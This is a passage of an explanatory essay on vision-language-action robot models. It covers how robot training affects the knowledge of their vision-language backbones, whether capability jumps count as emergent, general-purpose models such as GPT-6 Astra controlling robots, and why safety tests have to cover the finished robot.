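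Both models kept most of the backbone's ability to answer written questions about images, but they differed when they had to act. When told to pick up the item above Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character absent from the robot data, the model that wrote actions as language succeeded in 60% of 30 trials, and the one with action tokens succeeded in 30%. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The way a model expressed its movements therefore affected whether it could use the knowledge it had kept.

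The method sacrifices a lot of speed and dexterity. VLM2VLA took a median of 6.1 seconds to generate each group of actions, while the large RT-2 issued at least one command a second. VLM2VLA also could not rotate the gripper, and it relied on a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to determine when each step was complete.

### Does mixing in web data prevent forgetting?

RT-2's designers relied on web data to protect the backbone's knowledge, and Magma's results suggest this can work. Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) disagree in *TwinBrainVLA*. They trained two small Qwen VLMs for robot control, once on robot data alone and once on an equal mix of robot data and questions about images. With robot data alone, one model's score on a test of whether objects appear in a picture fell from 88.9% to 0.04%. Performance also fell steeply with the mix. Hancock and colleagues likewise report low scores on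 written tests for π0.5, a successor to π0 whose training included web data, but MolmoAct, another VLA with mixed training, did much better.

These written tests probably exaggerate the loss. The object test consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that had merely lost its knowledge would still get about half of them right. A score near zero suggests that the model has stopped producing usable answers. OpenVLA scored zero on most of Hancock and colleagues' written benchmarks, yet it chose the right colour 89% of the time in Act2Answer. The finding about co-training suggests that web data does not guarantee that knowledge survives robot training, but it does not establish that such robots can no longer act on their backbones' knowledge.

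The benefit of web data may also depend on how the model writes its actions. Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, retrained OpenVLA on RT-1's demonstrations and tested it on four simulated tasks. It succeeded in 35% of trials with robot data alone and 51% with vision-language data mixed in. When the model also wrote each movement as a string of ordinary digits, success rose to 78%. The researchers attribute this increase to robot data and web data sharing one output format. The tasks were familiar ones, such as picking up a can, so the gain concerns control more than knowledge of the world. The PaLI-X version of RT-2 partly matched this format because it used existing number tokens, but a number such as "138" was a bin's label rather than a distance.

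### Keeping or restoring the original model

Yu and colleagues' solution is to keep two copies of the VLM. One stays frozen, and the other learns to control the robot while using the frozen copy's internal features. In simulation, the better version of this design succeeded in 64.5% of trials, against 55.2% for the same VLM without the frozen copy. When a real arm had to pick up a block of an unfamiliar colour, the scores were 15 out of 30 with the frozen copy and 9 out of 30 without it. The frozen copy cannot forget anything, but these tasks involve spoons, carrots and coloured blocks, so they do not show whether the robot could use the copy's knowledge of celebrities or signs. Colour is also the kind of knowledge that survives ordinary robot training.

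Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, repair a VLA after its training has finished. Their method starts from the difference between the weights of the VLA and those of its backbone. For each layer, it splits this difference into components and learns how much of each to keep:

merged weights = VLM weights + Σ αₖ × (component *k* of the difference), with each αₖ between 0 and 1.

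Setting every α to 0 gives the original VLM, and setting every α to 1 gives the VLA. Using a single α for the whole model works badly. An even blend of PaliGemma and a version of π0 failed every robot task. With separate α values, π0.5's score on a standard test of questions about images rose from 8.2% to 48.7%, close to PaliGemma's 53.8%. Its success rates on three sets of simulated robot tasks hardly changed, going from 88% to 89%, 90% to 88%, and 96% to 93%.

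Good control therefore probably does not require losing the ability to answer questions. However, the method puts back weights from the original VLM rather than recovering hidden knowledge from the VLA. Aissi and colleagues also tested language and movement separately. The gap between VLM2VLA's two versions suggests that a merged model might describe a celebrity's photograph correctly and still put the can in front of the wrong photograph.

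### A different kind of forgetting

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* studies the loss of earlier robot tasks, so it conflicts less with the findings above than its title suggests. The paper trains models on simulated tasks one after another and measures forgetting as the average drop in success on a task between when the robot learned it and later stages of training. When training also replayed about 20% of the old demonstrations, π0 showed no average drop, while a small model without pretraining lost about 25 percentage points.

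The resistance to forgetting depended on replay. On one set of tasks, π0 lost 70 points on average without replay and none with it. Replay, like co-fine-tuning, keeps old data in the training mix, but the old data here was robot demonstrations. A model could therefore retain every earlier task in this experiment and still lack web knowledge, such as how to tell Taylor Swift from Tom Cruise.

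## What RT-2 shows about unforeseen gains in robot ability

Brohan and colleagues found many of RT-2's abilities by trying commands on a trained model. They could not have inferred these abilities from the robot data, which contained nothing about logos or celebrities. RT-2 is therefore a natural example for people who expect AI systems to gain unplanned abilities, and the word "emergent" encourages them to use it. But researchers also use "emergent" in senses that do not fit the RT-2 findings.

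### Jumps with model size

In research on language models, "emergent" usually refers to scale. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) uses the word for abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right to succeed. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its success rate is *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the success rate rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%, so steady improvement can look like a sudden jump. Robot trials often have the same all-or-nothing scoring, although a robot that can correct its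 errors will not follow the formula exactly.

The objection explains why a score can jump, but the jump may still be harmful or hard to foresee. People who work near a robot care whether it completes the task. Steady progress on the steps warns them only if somebody measured the steps and knew how many the task required.

Some recent jumps are also hard to attribute to the choice of a pass mark. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the odds that the best robot model beats π0, an older VLA. On precision tasks, it found no measurable progress between August 2025 and August 2026, then a 21-fold rise in those odds within three months. But the new leading models differ from the old ones in design and training as well as size, so this is evidence of sudden progress over time, not of a threshold in scale.

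RT-2 cannot provide evidence of a threshold in model size either. The team compared only two sizes of the PaLI-X version, 5 billion and 55 billion parameters, and the larger one did better. Either a gradual rise or a sudden jump, say at 20 billion, would produce this result. Telling them apart would require testing several sizes, including enough small ones to establish a trend and see whether the larger ones depart from it. The 12-billion-parameter PaLM-E version cannot serve as a third size because it has a different backbone. The team also never ran the smaller PaLI-X version on the 38 commands.

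### Skills from other robots' data

In *Open X-Embodiment*, which covers RT-2's successor, RT-2-X, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) use "emergent skills" in another sense. They mean skills that appear in another robot's data but not in the data of the robot under test. They pooled 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, with over a million recordings of 22 kinds of robot, and trained RT-2-X on data from nine robot arms.

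The researchers tested this on the robot that RT-2 had controlled, using objects and skills from Bridge, a dataset recorded on a smaller arm called WidowX. It was not obvious that anything would transfer. All movements used the same seven-number format, but the researchers had not aligned the robots' coordinate frames, so the same numbers could produce very different motions on different arms.

The table shows success rates on these skills and on the earlier tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and environments. "Image history" means the model also received earlier camera images.

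| Model | Starting weights | Web data in robot training | Image history | Robot data | Emergent skills | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2, 55 billion | Pretrained | Yes | No | RT-2's robot only | 27.3% | 62% |
| RT-2-X, 55 billion | Pretrained | Yes | No | All nine arms | 75.8% | 61% |
| RT-2-X, 55 billion | Pretrained | Yes | No | All except Bridge | 42.8% | 54% |
| RT-2-X, 5 billion | Pretrained | Yes | Yes | All nine arms | 44.4% | 52% |
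| RT-2-X, 5 billion | Pretrained | Yes | No | All nine arms | 14.5% | 30% |
| RT-2-X, 5 billion | From scratch | No | Yes | All nine arms | 0% | 1% |
| RT-2-X, 5 billion | Pretrained | No | Yes | All nine arms | 48.7% | 47% |

Adding data from the other robots nearly tripled RT-2's success rate on the new skills, and removing the Bridge dataset eliminated most of that gain. The added data made no difference in unfamiliar conditions, where RT-2 could already use knowledge from its backbone.

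Pretraining alone can't explain the gap between 75.8% for the large pretrained model and 0% for the small one trained from scratch, because the models also differ in size, image history and web data. The last two rows give a fair test of pretraining, which raised success from 0% to 48.7%. For size, the fair comparison is between 75.8% and 14.5%, both without image history. Adding image history to the small model raised its success from 14.5% to 44.4%, closing about half of that gap without a larger model. At 5 billion parameters, mixing in web data during robot training brought no benefit. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that their more varied robot data made it unnecessary.

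These skills were new to the robot but not hard to foresee. Anyone could have listed the candidates by reading the instructions in the Bridge dataset, which the researchers used to build their test. A developer who read only the demonstrations for their own robot would have missed them.

### Would a stronger backbone bring new abilities?

RT-2's own kind of emergence, in which web knowledge lets the robot act on concepts missing from its demonstrations, is a better argument for unforeseen gains. Nobody has a full list of what a VLA's backbone learned from a billion web examples, so a company that switches to a stronger backbone may get a robot that can follow commands nobody trained it on or thought to test.

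Robot training can destroy much of the backbone's knowledge, as OpenVLA's results with celebrities suggest. This forgetting limits how much a robot gains from its backbone, but it also makes the gain harder to predict, because even a complete list of the backbone's knowledge would not show which parts the robot could still use. The loss may not be permanent, as Aissi and colleagues' repair of π0.5 suggests.

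Another objection is that RT-2's abilities were not much of a surprise. Brohan and colleagues say they expected concepts to transfer but not new motions, and this is what they found. The expectation was reasonable, although they stated it in the same paper as the results, so it is not a prediction made in advance. Anyone who knew that PaLI-X could read numerals might have guessed that a robot built on it could move a banana to a "2". But they could not have known which commands would work, or how well, without running the robot. The PaLI-X version rarely failed with letters and numbers, but it usually failed with maths.

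The most direct challenge is to the idea that a better VLM makes a better robot. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, turned nine VLMs into robot models in the same way, adding less than 1% new parameters to each. They trained and tested them in three simulated environments. Calvin measures how many tasks out of five the robot completes in a row in an unfamiliar scene, and the other two measure success rates. These are five of the nine:

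| Backbone | Parameters of the robot model | Calvin (out of 5) | SimplerEnv | Libero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KosMos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.10 | 60% | 55% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.1 billion | 4.14 | 49% | 56% |
| PaliGemma | 2.9 billion | 3.51 | 55% | 44% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.8 billion | 4.04 | 58% | 46% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31.1 billion | 4.08 | 45% | 47% |

On Calvin, VLMs that were better at answering questions about images also made better robot models. The two abilities had no apparent relationship on SimplerEnv or Libero. KosMos-2, the smallest backbone, did best on SimplerEnv and beat the largest by 15 points. With 96 trials per model, this gap is only just larger than chance would explain.

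The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-VL on skills that seem useful for a robot, such as pointing at locations and judging distances. It got better at these skills, but the robot models made from it did slightly worse than before. Without pretraining, however, performance on Calvin and SimplerEnv collapsed.

These results count against assuming that each new backbone will improve a robot at every task. They are much weaker evidence about new semantic skills, because the tests mostly involve tasks for which the robot had demonstrations, like picking up a carrot or stacking cubes. They don't measure whether a backbone recognises more faces or warning signs. The results also give developers little reason to think they can predict how a new backbone will affect performance, since even training aimed at robot-related skills made performance worse.

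The argument therefore holds in a weaker form. A stronger backbone can change which commands the robot understands, though it does not reliably make the robot more capable. Developers can find out which commands are affected only by testing.

### The limit on movement

RT-2 learned no new movements from web data. It had trouble with handles, wiping, folding and tool use, and with commands that took several steps of reasoning to interpret.

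Some failures came from objects that moved in unfamiliar ways. The team trained a small 3-billion-parameter version to push blocks around a table, then tested it on other objects. When told to push a red marker to a video game controller, it went to the marker, which rolled off the table. When told to push a banana to an apple, it found the banana but made contact far from its centre of mass and could not control it. In both cases the model identified the correct object but had never learned how such an object moves.

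Robots have since learned many movements like those RT-2 could not perform. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of robot challenges admits he "wildly underestimated" what was possible. Robots can now insert keys and spread peanut butter without force sensors. But they learned these tasks from hundreds of demonstrations by human operators, which fits the RT-2 team's view that new movements have to come from data about movement.

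A harder case is GEN-1.5, which the robotics company Generalist AI introduced in August 2026. According to Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the company trained the model further on five minutes of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. When the robot had a banana instead of a brush, it swept with the banana. When it had a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl.

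Sweeping with a banana is much the same movement with a different object. The dustpan is more interesting because scooping requires different contact with the block. Generalist AI says the five minutes of demonstrations contained nothing like it and that, to the best of its knowledge, neither did the original training data. It checked by searching text descriptions of about 1.9 million scenes, which could have missed a similar movement that was described differently. It also gives no success rates for either tool, so these examples show what the robot can do but not how reliably it does it. On ten other short tasks, such as opening jars and zips, GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time after a single demonstration, without any change to its weights.

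GEN-1.5 suggests that a model with enough physical data can put together movements that nobody demonstrated. If so, a developer can no longer use a list of demonstrated movements to know everything the robot can do. GEN-1.5 does not show that web data can teach movement, since its makers describe it as trained "from the ground up on physical experience", recorded in homes, warehouses and factories, partly by people using handheld grippers.

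### General-purpose models as robot controllers

RT-2's team had to train a vision-language model on robot data before it could move a robot arm. In 2026, researchers began to get useful movement from general-purpose models without training them on robot data themselves.

In July 2026, chat models were still poor at controlling robots directly. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, gave several of them control of a simulated arm in a kitchen. After each movement, the model received new images and force-sensor readings, then chose the next displacement of the gripper, much as RT-2 did. The models completed between 0% and 5.5% of the tasks, and none could get a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. They did much better when they gave high-level commands to a controller that had already learned to move the robot.

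OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two months later and presented it as a model for computer work. The demonstrations included 3D models of a house and a car transmission. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how people then tried it on robots. An OpenAI employee had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, and the fifth attempt was strikingly good. Astra also briefly took first place on RoboDojo, a benchmark for robot control, ahead of specialised VLAs such as π0.5. It did this by specifying the positions the gripper should move to, without a robotics model to carry out its instructions.

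Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is considerably better. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 量子位, reports tests by the robotics company XDOF on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in 19.6% of trials, compared with 41.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model was also the first to tie a knot in a rope and the first to spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

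Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models on a simulated humanoid with ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes per task, with different rooms and lighting. Practice matters here because a model could work out a method beforehand and reuse it.

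Astra comes closer than RT-2 to the unforeseen gain implied by the argument about backbones. Williams quotes Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, as saying that Astra's abilities "kind of shocked people" in robotics. Berman and colleagues had written in July that they expected future models to improve, so the surprise was the size and speed of the improvement. By late November, Playground ranked language models first and second among all the robot controllers it tracks.

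Whether Astra also overturns the RT-2 team's view of movement depends on its training data. If OpenAI used no robot recordings, general training on text, images and computer use can produce motor skills after all, perhaps through better spatial reasoning. If it used many, Astra is closer to a very large VLA. It is unclear which is true, but OpenAI has its own robotics staff, so it may have included robot data.

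Speed is still a serious limit. GEN-1.5 produces movements at 100 steps a second, but Astra pauses for seconds to compute its next movement, which makes it slower than even the large RT-2. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, whereas the models they tested could issue one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. They paused the simulation while each model computed, so the models would score even lower in real time. Delays matter less for an arm fixed to a bench, which can wait between commands.

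A slow general-purpose model can also supervise a fast VLA. In Berman and colleagues' tests, the supervised VLA usually did slightly worse than the VLA alone, even with the best supervisors. But the strongest models already helped on tasks that the VLA could not do by itself.

### What safety tests have to cover

RT-2 itself showed no dangerous ability and no goals of its own. It imitated human operators and acted only when someone gave it a command, and its tasks mostly involved moving grocery items.

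RT-2 shows that a robot can act on commands beyond its list of trained tasks. A tester could have tried all eight of its trained kinds of skill in an afternoon, but the model could apply them to anything its backbone helped it recognise. This matters for safety because an ordinary movement can be harmful with the wrong object or in the wrong place. A robot could use almost the same movement to put a can next to a photograph or a bottle of bleach among the drinking glasses. Checking that it moves smoothly and avoids collisions would not reveal whether it would carry out a command to move the bleach there.

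*Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether models recognise undesirable instructions and scenes. Some of its scenarios are based on hospital injury reports. The best-performing model followed a set of rules generated from such data, and its judgements matched people's 84.3% of the time.

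A good score on such a test does not guarantee safe behaviour, because the model answers in words. In Act2Answer, for example, OpenVLA did no better than guessing on public signs that its backbone could usually identify when answering in text. A VLM might recognise a warning label when asked about it, but the robot built on that VLM might not act on the label. Developers therefore need to test the finished robot as well as its backbone, and to repeat both tests whenever they change the backbone.

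General-purpose models make this harder, because their developers may not know which robots they will control. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* argues that AI agents may soon be able to operate any robot or other device connected to the internet. It identifies delays and lower reliability as the main obstacles for now, and predicts that both can be overcome. Someone testing such a model before release would have to consider robots the developer has never seen and commands it has never tried.
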